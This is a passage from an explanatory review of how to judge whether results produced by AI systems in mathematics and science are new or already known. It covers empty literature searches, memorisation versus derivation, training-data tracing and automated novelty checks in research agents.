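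In the first group, the ideas that Qwen3 rated more novel tended to score lower against the later papers, with a rank correlation of −0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the second group, the correlation was −0.14, which could easily be chance. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound new and undervalue those that anticipate real research.

The first group includes 23 "hidden gems", ideas that scored above the median against later papers but received a below-median overall rating from Qwen3. One idea was to chain several models together to make image generators more efficient, and it matched a later paper with 53 citations. Qwen3 had rated it 7.33, slightly below the group's average of 7.44, so calling this a dismissal would be an exaggeration.

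The negative correlation may also have a simpler explanation. Qwen3 came out in 2025, so its training data probably included many of the "later" papers. It may have given an idea a low rating because the idea matched one of those papers. That rating may have been right given the training data, even though it was wrong by the standard of what was known in June 2023.

Llama also had an unfair advantage. Its training data ran until December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to anticipate. Jiang describes these six months as a safety margin, but the overlap weakens the test. One of the matches Jiang highlights is IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators that researchers posted in August 2023, so Llama's training data might have included it. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their model's proposals only with papers that appeared after its training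 data ended.

Even without these problems, a later match isn't the same as novelty. An obvious next step that many groups are about to take will match many later papers, while a strange idea may match none. Even a perfect judge's novelty ratings should therefore correlate somewhat negatively with later matches. Jiang acknowledges that the method favours conformity and may undervalue ideas that open up new directions.

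### Mistaken prior work and old training data

A model can also dismiss a new result by citing a paper that doesn't exist, or a real one that doesn't contain the result. The evidence for this is anecdotal, and neither PRISM nor HindSight measures how often it happens. Phan and colleagues found that about 3.6% of the flaws raised by one system, Reviewer2, were invalid, compared with 16.2% for another, CycleReviewer. But these figures include misreadings and unreasonable requests as well as inventions, and statements about novelty are tested separately. That test would treat an imaginary paper and a real one that the search missed as equally unsupported.

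A false claim that a result is already known is probably less dangerous when it cites an invented paper, because a reader who tries to open the paper will usually discover the problem. A real paper on the right subject is more convincing. For example, a reviewer who half remembered the theorems of Kun and Thom could have told OpenAI that its non-sofic group was a known consequence of them. Someone would have to read both theorems closely to see the mistake.

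Old training data should mostly cause the opposite error, since a model that wasn't trained on a recent paper is likely to treat its findings as new. But it could also lead a model to reject a new result that contradicts what it learned. For example, a model whose data ended in the summer of 2026 would have learned that the best upper bound for ω was about 2.371, and Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the true value was 2. If that model saw a proof that ω is exactly 9/4 and couldn't search for recent work, it would have good reason to doubt the proof. It would be judging the result false rather than already known, but a researcher who trusted that judgment would drop the result either way. This example is hypothetical, and the existing evidence that old training data leads models to reject new research is anecdotal.

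## Why does a search that finds nothing prove so little?

A single earlier paper is enough to show that a result is known. An empty search is harder to interpret, because either nobody has published the result or somebody has and the search missed it. People and AI systems both usually stop looking long before they can rule out a missed publication.

### Where known results hide

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) contains many of the best examples. In it, Sawhney and Sellke explain why people had missed the solutions that GPT-5 found to problems on Bloom's list.

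The answer to Problem 515 is hard to search for because it uses different vocabulary and follows from a more general theorem. The problem concerns a function f given by a power series that converges everywhere in the complex plane and isn't a polynomial. Erdős asked whether there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|^(−λ) is finite for every positive λ. A 1984 paper had the answer, but it deals with integrals of e^(−F), where F is any "subharmonic" function, meaning that its value at the centre of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. If we choose F = λ log|f|, then e^(−F) becomes |f|^(−λ), and Erdős's question is a special case. The paper mentions neither Erdős nor his question. A reader who finds it still has to check that its definition allows F to be minus infinity, because log|f| is minus infinity wherever f is zero.

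Sometimes the published theorem is about a related question. Part of Erdős problem 750 asks for a network that can't be coloured with finitely many colours unless two linked points share a colour, and in which any m points include at least (½ − ε)m with no links among them. A 1982 paper proves that a network with the same colouring property exists in which any m points include (1 − ε)m that split into two groups, with no links inside either group. The larger group has at least (½ − ε/2)m points, which is more than Erdős asked for. Deducing the answer from the paper's theorem takes one line, but a keyword search can't do it.

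The solution to Problem 1043 was hard to find because Christian Pommerenke gave it in a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and the published review of the paper didn't mention it. Language was another obstacle, since most of the work was in an earlier paper of his in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. Results in famous books can be missed too. Johannes Kepler published his classification of the semiregular tilings of the plane in 1619, in the same book as his third law of planetary motion, yet mathematicians have rediscovered it at least three times, most recently in 1905, when two people did so at once.

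Mathematicians often search by following citations from the paper that posed a question, but this can also fail. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper full of other problems, and about 700 later works cite that paper. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 before finding that a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős" had solved it. Following later citations would not have helped with problem 707, because, as Feng and colleagues note, Marshall Hall gave a counterexample in passing in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the conjecture.

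A searcher may find the title of the right paper but be unable to read the paper. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Re²Math*, took 200 places where a published proof cites an outside theorem and tried to obtain the cited source automatically. They succeeded for 67 to 74, depending on the run. Paywalls are only one possible reason for the failures, and a person with access to a university library would do better.

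Theses and unpublished work are even harder to find. In his 1900 doctoral thesis on prices at the Paris stock exchange, Louis Bachelier worked out much of the mathematics of Brownian motion, five years before Albert Einstein did so independently. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish left behind many discoveries that nobody knew about, and others made them again.

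A source can also be easy to find and still be missed because nobody asks for it. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had wondered for years how few checks a certain kind of error-correcting code needs. GPT-5 helped them find the exact answer, and they then learned that Noga Alon had posted it almost three years earlier. They called the codes "clique-avoiding codes", while Alon's paper was called "Graph-Codes". When someone asked GPT-5 Pro in a new session whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper and the theorem.

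### People have always rediscovered things

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that cases like these were normal. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that the history of science contains thousands of independent discoveries of similar things. Some were almost simultaneous, and in others a scientist unknowingly repeated what somebody had found years before. Two other sociologists, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, had compiled a list of about 150 in 1922. People had also rediscovered many times the idea that multiple discovery is common, and Merton's partial list of people who had reached it includes Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Einstein.

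Merton explained that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to the problem. Two years earlier, in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), he had proposed a stronger hypothesis, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". According to the London Review of Books, Merton thought that others would also have made a discovery made only once if somebody had not got there first, and he cited scientists' anxiety about priority as evidence.

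The strong claim, that other researchers would have reached the same result anyway, is difficult to test because people usually stop working on a problem when they hear it has been solved. But the weaker claim, that people often reach the same result separately, is well documented and is reason enough to doubt a search that finds nothing. It applies to AI systems at least as much as to people, because they start from much the same literature.

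Specialist reviewers give little protection against mistaking a known result for a new one, as a well-known case shows. In 1994 the medical journal *Diabetes Care* published a paper in which Mary Tai described a way to measure the total area under a patient's blood-sugar curve by dividing it into narrow strips and adding them up. This is the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in calculus. It is in countless textbooks, but someone searching the medical literature for ways to analyse glucose curves might well not open one.

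In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for a related situation, in which the pieces of a discovery are in print but nobody has put them together. Spasser (1997), in *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge*, describes it as two literatures that are logically related but don't cite each other. In Swanson's best-known example, some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, tend to have viscous blood. Nobody had concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Besides undrawn conclusions, *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* lists published refutations that nobody has connected to the hypothesis they refute, and evidence that is weak in each paper but strong when combined.

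Language models are good at combining findings from scattered papers, and Co-Scientist's hypothesis about phage tails was an inference of this kind. But this isn't a reliable way to produce new results. Davies (1990), in *Generating New Knowledge by Retrieving Information*, pointed out that databases are incomplete and searches of them miss things, so some of these inferences will already be in a paper that the search didn't retrieve.

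### What an empty search is worth

We can put a rough number on this. Let p be the chance that a solution is already in print, and r the chance that a search would find it if it is. After an empty search, the chance that the solution is in print anyway is

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p).

Suppose that of 130 solutions, 80 are in print and 50 are new, so that p = 8/13. A search with r = 0.8 finds 64 of the 80 and misses 16. It also finds nothing for the 50 new ones, so it finds nothing in 66 cases. In 16 of those 66, or about 24%, the solution was already in print.

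| Chance that it is in print (p) | Chance that a search would find it (r) | Chance that it is in print after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| 8/13 | 0.8 | 24% |
| 8/13 | 0.95 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 1% |

The values of r and the 5% are assumptions. The 8/13 is the share of Aletheia's 13 meaningful answers that counted as already known in January 2026. This sample is tiny and highly selected, and the true share may be higher. The revised count of nine raises the 24% to 31%.

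A second search helps if it can find what the first one missed. If two searches each have an 80% chance of finding a published solution and fail independently, both will miss it only 4% of the time, and the chance that the solution is in print falls from 24% to about 6%. But two searches that use the same database and keywords will mostly miss the same papers. Bubeck and colleagues report that Bloom, Tao and others began to post their own unsuccessful searches with language models on the Erdős site, and they call such a post a "soft certificate" that the solution is probably not in the literature. If the models consult similar sources, ten of these certificates are much weaker evidence than ten independent searches, though they are still better than just the label "open".

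### How often do searches succeed?

Some measurements of r exist for mathematics. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen and colleagues, 2026) describes TheoremSearch, an engine that looks for individual theorems instead of whole papers. Almost all of its 9.2 million statements come from arXiv, the main public archive of mathematical preprints. A language model describes each theorem in plain English, without symbols, and a second model turns the description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. The engine does the same with the user's query and returns the closest matches.

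To test the search engine, three mathematicians described 111 results from memory, without looking at the engine's descriptions. The table shows how often the right result was among the first 20 the engine returned.

| Tool | Right theorem | Right paper |
|---|---|---|
| TheoremSearch | 45.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.0% | – |
| ChatGPT 5.2 with web search | 19.8% | – |
| Google, restricted to arXiv | – | 37.8% |
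| arXiv's own search | – | 2.7% |

With r = 0.45 and p = 8/13, an empty search still leaves a 47% chance that the solution is in print. With ChatGPT's r of 19.8%, the chance is 56%, only slightly below the initial 62%.

These figures are for one query and 20 results, and a searcher who tries several wordings and follows references should do better. But the test also made searching easier, because every theorem was in the collection and the people describing the theorems knew the papers they came from. Somebody who has just rediscovered a theorem may describe it in different terms. In preliminary tests on only 7,356 statements, versions of the engine built with the same two models found 74% to 76% of the targets, so a larger literature probably also makes each theorem harder to find.

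Searching is even harder when one knows only what a theorem should do. Lyu and colleagues hid the citation at each of their 200 places in proofs, then had seven language models infer what was missing and write one Google Scholar query for each. The source cited in the original proof was among the first 20 results in 10.5% of cases for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.5% for the worst. These figures understate how often the models found something useful, because other sources can contain a suitable theorem. But most of the difficulty of turning a mathematical need into search terms is real. Even a sensible query such as "Steinberg group polynomial gluing property" may fail to find a usable source for the result it describes.

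A preprint archive that started in 1991 is also a poor place to look for older work. *Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search engine that covers 8.07 million statements from 1,900 textbooks and 435,000 journal papers published between 1826 and 2025. The paper doesn't report how often the engine finds a known theorem, and the collection has large gaps. The researchers could get only some of the papers from the 180 journals they selected, and only 1,900 of the 3,300 textbooks on their list.

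*Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) tested the coverage of both engines with papers that mathematicians had withdrawn from arXiv because somebody else had already proved the result. Twelve of the withdrawal notices named the earlier work. Most of these works were from before 1991, and Porto found none of the 12 in either engine. If a work isn't in the collection, r is zero however good the search is. But the test was small, and Porto searched for the works by name, while both engines match the meaning of a theorem's statement, so some of the 12 theorems could be in the collections even though the name searches didn't find them.

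A search that finds plenty can be more misleading than one that finds nothing. According to KMWorld's *Knowledge abundance*, Swanson called this "the fallacy of abundance", in which users see many relevant search results and don't notice that better ones are missing. One of Porto's withdrawn papers contained two results. The search found the source of one, which the paper had already credited, but missed the source of the other. The paper was withdrawn because that other result was a theorem Hardy and Littlewood had proved around 1928.

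### Easy problems and famous problems

The other number in the calculation, p, depends on how the problem was chosen. Consider an invented list of 700 "open" problems, 100 easy and 600 hard. People have already published solutions to 60 of the easy problems and 30 of the hard ones, which is 90 of the 700, or 13%. Suppose an AI system tries them all and solves half of the easy problems and none of the hard ones. If it solves easy problems equally often whether or not a solution is in print, about 30 of the 50 it solves, or 60%, already have a published solution. The share is higher than 13% because the system solves only easy problems, which are more likely to have been solved before.

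This is why we can't apply Aletheia's 8/13 to every problem on Bloom's list, let alone to mathematics in general. The system may also favour already-solved problems directly, because a model is more likely to solve a problem if it read the solution during training. Both effects raise p for the problems that an AI sweep solves, and the published counts don't separate them.

For a famous problem such as the unit distance conjecture, p should be low because easy solutions would have attracted attention, and r should be high because so many people have looked for a solution. But this applies only to the main result. A lemma halfway through the proof can be as obscure as anything on Bloom's list, and general readers have no reason to look for it.

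Fame also attracts competitors, which can lead to the simultaneous discoveries Merton described. Porto writes that families of related counterexamples in higher dimensions were circulating within days of Alpöge announcing a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. In such a case, old journals matter less than which of several public documents came first. Establishing that requires precise dates. Porto's own software takes dates from arXiv's paper numbers, which give only the year and month, so it can't settle priority between papers that appeared a few days apart.

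### Why a Lean proof doesn't help

Lean checks the steps of a proof without comparing it to earlier papers. A proof copied from a textbook passes just as an original one does, so a Lean proof doesn't reduce the uncertainty about whether someone proved the result earlier.

One could instead look for the theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Lean's "exact?" command searches for an existing theorem that proves a given statement. If it finds one, the result is known, but we learn very little from a failed search, because Mathlib has about 230,000 theorems, compared with the 9.2 million statements in TheoremSearch, which is itself far from complete. Treating everything outside Mathlib as new would also count many trivial statements as discoveries.

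Lean doesn't guarantee that the theorem it checked is the intended one. Porto used language models to translate the statements of published theorems into Lean, and in the first run all five files were empty. Lean accepted them because an empty file contains no errors. After Porto required some content, one file defined "congruent number", a term for certain whole numbers that are areas of right-angled triangles, as "true". A later version had a correct definition but left out the theorem. A person still has to read the formal statement and compare it with the original.

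Lean can help once someone has found a possible earlier source. A researcher can write both statements in Lean, which can then check a proof that the old one implies the new one. For problem 515, that would settle whether the 1984 theorem allows functions that fall to minus infinity.

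## Can a model tell remembering from deriving?

A search can show that a result was already published, but not where the model got it. When experts found the answer to problem 1089 in a 1981 paper, they still didn't know whether Aletheia had worked out its proof or reproduced something from its training data. The result is an independent rediscovery only if Aletheia worked out the proof, and asking the model usually doesn't establish whether it did.

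### What training leaves behind

Training a language model repeatedly adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct next piece of each text slightly more likely. Every document changes the same weights, and nothing records which document caused which change. If a theorem appears in a paper, a textbook and some lecture notes, their effects blend together.

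A model can still learn who proved something, because texts often contain names and titles. But it learns the attribution as a separate fact, and many texts contain the argument without it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 questions about scientific papers and had it name the source of each answer without looking anything up. Its answers scored 93.0 out of 100 for accuracy, but its citations scored 0.0. On questions about Wikipedia articles, whose titles are easier to guess, 23% of its citations supported the answer.

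GPT-4.1's zero is a little harsh, because Huang and colleagues accepted only the paper from which they had taken the question, although others might support the answer. GPT-4.1 also had to produce titles freely, while the smaller models could only choose from a fixed list. But even with the list, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights got just 2.4% of its citations right after extra training on documents with their titles attached. To raise this to 32.6%, the researchers had to generate about seven times as much text as the documents contained, much of it practice in linking facts to titles.

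They also tested Qwen2.5 on invented documents that it couldn't have seen before. After repeated training on these, the model could name a document's title 74.6% of the time when given the full text, but only 6.0% when given a question and its own answer. The model had learned to link documents to their titles, but the link depended on the documents' wording, which is missing when the model answers in its own words. A model that rewrites a proof in new notation may be unable to name its source for the same reason.

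### People lose track of sources too

Psychologists use the word cryptomnesia for mistaking a memory for a new idea. In a 2007 experiment by Stark and colleagues, which *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarises, people imagined or tried to improve ideas that came from others. Later they were asked directly whose idea each one was. People who had tried to improve an idea were more likely to claim it as their own, but imagining an idea didn't have this effect.

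Like people, language models can retain an idea but lose its source, though for a different reason. A person heard or read the idea on a particular occasion, and a reminder may bring back the memory of that occasion. Ordinary training doesn't store such memories, so a model may have none to recover.

Feng and colleagues applied the phrase "subconscious plagiarism" to Aletheia's solution of problem 1089, and it covers this kind of loss. An AI system can plagiarize this way without intending to and without repeating anyone's wording, so the phrase also fits a proof in completely new notation. But it applies only if the knowledge came from training, which is very hard to check.

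### What a reasoning log can show

In the first version of their paper, Feng and colleagues listed three rediscoveries, problems 397, 659 and 1089. They scanned Aletheia's reasoning logs for all three and found no sign that it had taken its solution directly from the published one. They add that it could still have absorbed the solution during training, or picked it up from another source that repeated the argument.

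A log records the text a model generated while it worked and the pages it opened, so it can show that an agent opened a paper and copied the proof. But it doesn't record when the model uses something stored in its weights. A model writes out a proof one piece at a time whether it is remembering the proof or working it out, so the two logs can look the same. False starts are only weak evidence of a derivation, because a model that had partly absorbed an argument might also need several attempts.

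Logs are more useful for ruling out recent sources than old ones. They let the team rule out van Doorn's recent comment as Aletheia's source for problem 935, but they can't rule out a paper from 1981, because it could have been in the model's training data.

Many results fall between remembering and deriving, because a model can remember a known method and adapt it to derive a new result. Kevin Barreto, one of Feng's co-authors, helped obtain GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to problems 205, 401, 728 and 729, and stresses that the arguments closely follow earlier human ones. Three of them seem to draw on work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance. For problem 1051, the team could not identify an earlier argument that directly inspired Aletheia's solution, although the solution uses a classical criterion.

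### Asking the model where an answer came from

Models can sometimes report the source of an answer if the source is in the prompt. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four open models a one-sentence document followed by a question. If the document stated that the capital of France was Tokyo, the models answered "Tokyo", as instructed. If the document was irrelevant, they answered "Paris" from their own knowledge. The researchers then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from knowledge.

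To find out what the reply depended on, the researchers edited the model's cache, which holds intermediate results for the text it has already processed. Removing or replacing the document's part of the cache after the model had answered never changed the reply. They then replaced the part for the question and answer with the same part from another run, where the words were identical but the answer had come from the other source. This changed the reply every time. The models were evidently using a trace left while they answered, rather than rereading the document.

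So a model's report can depend on how it produced the answer. But the researchers kept only runs where the original report was correct, so they didn't measure how often such reports are right. The trace is also specific to the current conversation, and it distinguishes the supplied document from what the model learned in training. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar distinction inside three models, from their middle layers onward. A proof reproduced from training and one worked out from scratch would both count as the model's own knowledge.

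Asking whether a model knows a particular paper is also less informative than it looks. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) asked 21 models to recite the background sections of papers in its test. The models reproduced almost none of the text, and 91% reported that the paper was unknown to them. But nearly all the papers had appeared after the models' training data ended, so "unknown" was usually correct, and the test doesn't show whether a model would recognise a paper it had trained on.

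Researchers can also look for signs of exposure without asking the model. A sentence should be easier for a model to predict if the model was trained on it. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested this with OLMo-2 and Pythia, two model families whose public training data let anyone count how often a sentence appears. The study took 747 sentences from the middle of six novels and compared how predictable each was for one model from each family. Sentences were slightly more predictable for the model whose training data contained more copies, but the rank correlation was only about −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect relation.

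The trace was stronger for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies in the training data. When these lines were paired at random with altered lines that weren't in the training data, the real line was more predictable to a small OLMo-2 model in about 83% of pairs, compared with 60% in a similar test with ordinary sentences. There were only 12 famous lines, so the 83% is rough. Even the 60% may have little to do with memory. Originals were more predictable than versions with one word changed by about the same amount whether they had appeared once or a hundred times, which suggests that the difference came from the author's better choice of word.

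A remark in an old mathematics paper is unlikely to have a thousand exact copies. A model may still learn something from it, because the same idea may recur in other words, and larger models may retain more than the ones in this test, which had at most 13 billion weights. A sentence's predictability is therefore poor evidence either way.

### Why a citation might be missing

In the sphere-packing dispute, Miller suggested that the citation was missing either because OpenAI was careless or because its model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that the company could no longer find the right sources. Miller preferred to believe the second explanation, because carelessness would fit too well with the plagiarism allegations OpenAI already faced.

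GPT-4.1's failure to name its sources makes the digestion theory plausible as an account of the model's memory. But a person or model can find a source without remembering where the idea came from, by searching for a description of the idea. Miller found the 2016 paper by typing four words into Google. The manuscript lacked the citation because no person or model ran that search or acted on the result, so carelessness is the better explanation. This would be true even if Astra had derived the step from the textbook formula by itself, since the earlier paper would still have been relevant.

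Most research on citation by language models is about looking sources up. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, counts 126 studies of this approach and 25 of citing from memory. Huang and colleagues found that looking sources up worked better than citing from memory when the search engine was good, but worse when it was poor. Neither method shows where the model got an idea. A paper found by searching shows that the idea was known, but the model may have learned it from a textbook. A correct citation from memory names a document that supports the statement, but not necessarily the one the model learned it from.

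### Searching the training data

If a model's training data are available, one can check whether its words appear in them. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. The largest of these was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The tool uses an index that sorts every position in this text alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase much as one would look up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest exact matches for each part of an answer, keeps the most unusual ones and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

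In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from AIME, an American mathematics contest. The tool found one step of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four objects from ten, word for word in the training data. That calculation is routine, so the match doesn't show that the model copied the solution. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer or as a citation for it.

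Exact matching also misses rewording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method at tracing longer pieces of copied code with renamed variables, because every new name interrupts the match. Mathematicians often change notation, so a solution to Erdős problem 515 written in Erdős's own terms might not share any formulas with the 1984 theorem that answers it.

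The opposite error is possible too. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) argues that a model can complete a text word for word even when a search for matching text doesn't find it in the training data.

An AI company could run this kind of search on its own data. OpenAI, for example, could search its data for Cohn and Miller's paper, or for Thom's conversations about non-sofic groups, and report whether it contains them. That would show whether Astra had trained on them, but not whether it had used them.

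### Estimating which documents mattered

Influence functions try to measure use directly. They estimate how much worse a model would predict a given output if someone removed one training example and trained the model again. Doing this for real would take a separate training run for every example, so researchers approximate it with

influence ≈ g(output) · H⁻¹ · g(example).

Here g is a list with one number for each weight, showing how the prediction error on that text would change if the weight increased slightly. The matrix H describes the curvature of the error as the weights change together. If we ignore H for a model with two weights, an output with the list (2, 1) and a training example with the list (3, −1) give a score of 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. The positive score means training on the example helped the model predict the output. An example with the list (1, −2) gives a score of 0,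 so training on it made no difference.

The approximation assumes that training has brought the error to a true minimum, which rarely happens with large models. It can also miss documents that matter as a group. If ten papers contain the same argument, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, so all ten get low scores.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the influence method in cases where they could check its answers. They trained one model on the full text and another on the same text without any sentences that had a certain grammatical feature or were about a certain fact. If only the first model learned the feature or fact, those sentences must have taught it, and a good influence method should find them. The examples the method ranked as influential were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the feature or fact. The models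 were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. Earlier work, which they cite, used models with 7 and 35 billion weights and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Checking the estimates takes a lot of computation even for small models. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, the retraining took about 5,700 hours of processor time.

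According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), influence methods have shown that models learn to reason from documents that demonstrate procedures. Even a proof that a model works out for itself would therefore have influential training documents. To show that the model copied the proof, someone would have to read those documents and find this particular argument in them.

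### Training only on old text

Dates offer a cleaner test of what models can do in general, because a model can't have memorised a result that nobody had found when its training data ended. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as the results in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: could a model trained on text up to 1911 discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915?

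Talkie hasn't done anything of that kind. When Levine and colleagues showed it examples of computer programs, it could write some new ones, but only single-line programs or small changes to the examples. Poor scans are part of the problem. In their experiments, with the same amount of computing, a model trained on old books transcribed by conventional software got only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning up the text raised this to about 70%. If a model like this fails to find relativity, it may be because the model is weak, not because the step is beyond language models.

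A success would be hard to interpret too, because later facts leak into the data through wrong dates and modern introductions to old books. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues also used modern Claude models to train it for conversation, which may have introduced more later facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks in another model by asking it about 2,344 dated events and counting correct answers about events after the cutoff. A leaked hint about a scientific idea would be harder to detect than a leaked fact about a war.

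*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to behave as if it were 1913 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. Blocking recent papers from the model's searches doesn't help much either, because, as *IdeaScientist* (2026) acknowledges, the model may already have absorbed them.

Researchers can instead test modern models on work published after their training data ended, but the results so far are mixed. In *InquiTree* (2026), which used 30 papers, research agents did worse on papers published after their cutoffs, as expected if they had relied on memory for the older ones. But the later papers may have been harder. *IdeaTaste* (2026) controlled for such differences by scoring human papers in the same way. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose data ended in March 2026, matched the research ideas of papers from before that date no better than those of later papers.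 The two studies set different tasks, so memory may help an agent carry out a study but not propose one.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that models can go beyond their training data. Its theory starts from an old statistical rule. If a collector catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that occur only once in the training data estimates how much the data leave out. A model whose probabilities match the data will make statements outside those data about that often, and some of them will be true.

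The other statements will be false, and the theory relates their number to the number of discoveries. If half of the plausible candidates are true, a model will produce, on average, one false statement for every discovery. If only a fifth are true, it will produce four.

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two families of open models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would have a given effect on gene activity. They varied how many facts occurred only once in the training sets, then counted exact matches with records dated after the models' cutoffs. More single-occurrence facts consistently led to more matches. The models therefore seem to have reached answers they couldn't have memorised, provided that the answers were new at the recorded date. Materials may not be, since the tantalum chromium oxide from 1972 reappeared under a different formula.

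## How do automated novelty checks work, and how often do they err?

A novelty check is an automated step that compares a proposed idea with prior work and passes or rejects it. Many research agents run one before spending money on experiments, because a model can't reliably recognise from memory that an idea is old. A check that is too lenient lets the agent write papers about known methods, while one that is too strict makes it throw away new ideas.

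### From an idea to a verdict

A typical check has three steps. A language model reads the idea and writes a few search queries. A database, usually Semantic Scholar, returns the titles and abstracts of the best matches. A model then compares the idea with these abstracts and decides whether any describes the same work.

The final comparison can only match an idea to a paper that the search has found. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, measured how much the search matters. Their system collects papers using several kinds of search and keeps the 100 closest to the idea in meaning. GPT-4o then ranks these by whether they share the idea's purpose, method, evaluation and field of application, and a model compares the idea with the top ten. The full system recognised 52 of 58 ideas that were already known, compared with three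 when the ten papers came straight from a keyword search.

The verdict can evidently also depend on one or two papers in the ranking. When GPT-4o ranked papers by general relevance instead, about eight of the ten papers stayed the same on average, but the system recognised only eight of the 58 ideas. This part of the study included no new ideas, so we don't know whether the better ranking also caused more false alarms.

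Developers also set very different standards for how similar an idea must be to existing work before it is rejected. In *The AI Scientist* (2024), Lu, Lu and colleagues tell the model to be "a harsh critic for novelty" and to reject an idea if it finds a paper that overlaps significantly. CoI-Agent, described in *Chain of Ideas* (2024) by researchers at Alibaba and two universities, rejects an idea only if it and an existing one can be "considered identical". It then generates another idea, using the rejected one as an example of what to avoid.

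Si and colleagues at Stanford built a third check, which Gupta and Pruthi's fresh proposals had passed. It picks out the papers most relevant to an idea and compares the idea with each one separately. It rejects the idea if any one paper has both the same problem and the same approach.

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu et al., October 2026), a survey of 17 research pipelines, describes other systems with looser novelty checks. AutoResearchClaw counts shared words and gives a recommendation that a person can ignore. ResearchAgent rates originality from 1 to 5 without a new search, and uses the rating to improve ideas rather than to reject them. Google's Co-Scientist discards some hypotheses in a first review that relies on the model's memory, and searches the literature only for the rest. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, calculates a novelty score instead of giving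 a verdict. The score puts 70% of the weight on how much the idea differs from papers in Semantic Scholar and 30% on a model's own estimate.

The choice of model can matter as much as the instructions. Shahid and colleagues tested three sets of instructions on 32 ideas that two experts had labelled, using the same ten papers per idea for every set. With GPT-4o, their own instructions matched the experts on 81% of the ideas and the Stanford filter's on 78%, a difference of one idea. The AI Scientist's instructions matched on 47%, partly because GPT-4o reached no conclusion on 18 of the 32 ideas and the software counts an undecided idea as not novel. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the Stanford instructions, agreement fell to 56%. The two experts also wrote the examples in Shahid and colleagues' instructions, and they had disagreed with each other on 8 of 51 ideas in one round of labelling.

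### Measuring both kinds of error

The catch rate is the share of already-known ideas that a check rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of new ideas that it wrongly rejects. A check that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate, so we need both numbers. Liu and colleagues combine them as

J = catch rate − false-alarm rate.

A perfect check has J = 1. One that rejects everything, nothing or a random selection has J = 0.

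The researchers replaced each check's live search with a search of a reference pool, a fixed set of earlier papers, so they could tell which ideas counted as known. They then tested the checks on four kinds of proposal.

| Proposals | Number | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers disguised as new ideas | 380 | Reject if the source is in the pool, pass if it isn't |
| AI-generated ideas that researchers later realised | 400 | Pass |
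| Conference submissions with one contribution disputed by a reviewer | 160 | Find the earlier paper, but don't reject the whole proposal for that alone |
| New ideas with one known contribution spliced in | 100 | Pass and name the source |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the disguises by rewriting 95 machine-learning papers, each at four levels of difficulty. The papers all appeared after March 2026, so the model acting as judge couldn't have trained on them. The lightest disguise changes "we did" to "we propose". The second rewords everything, and the third also changes the motivation and leaves out the method's original name. The heaviest starts from a different problem and removes specific numbers, so that a hurried reader would take it for unrelated work.

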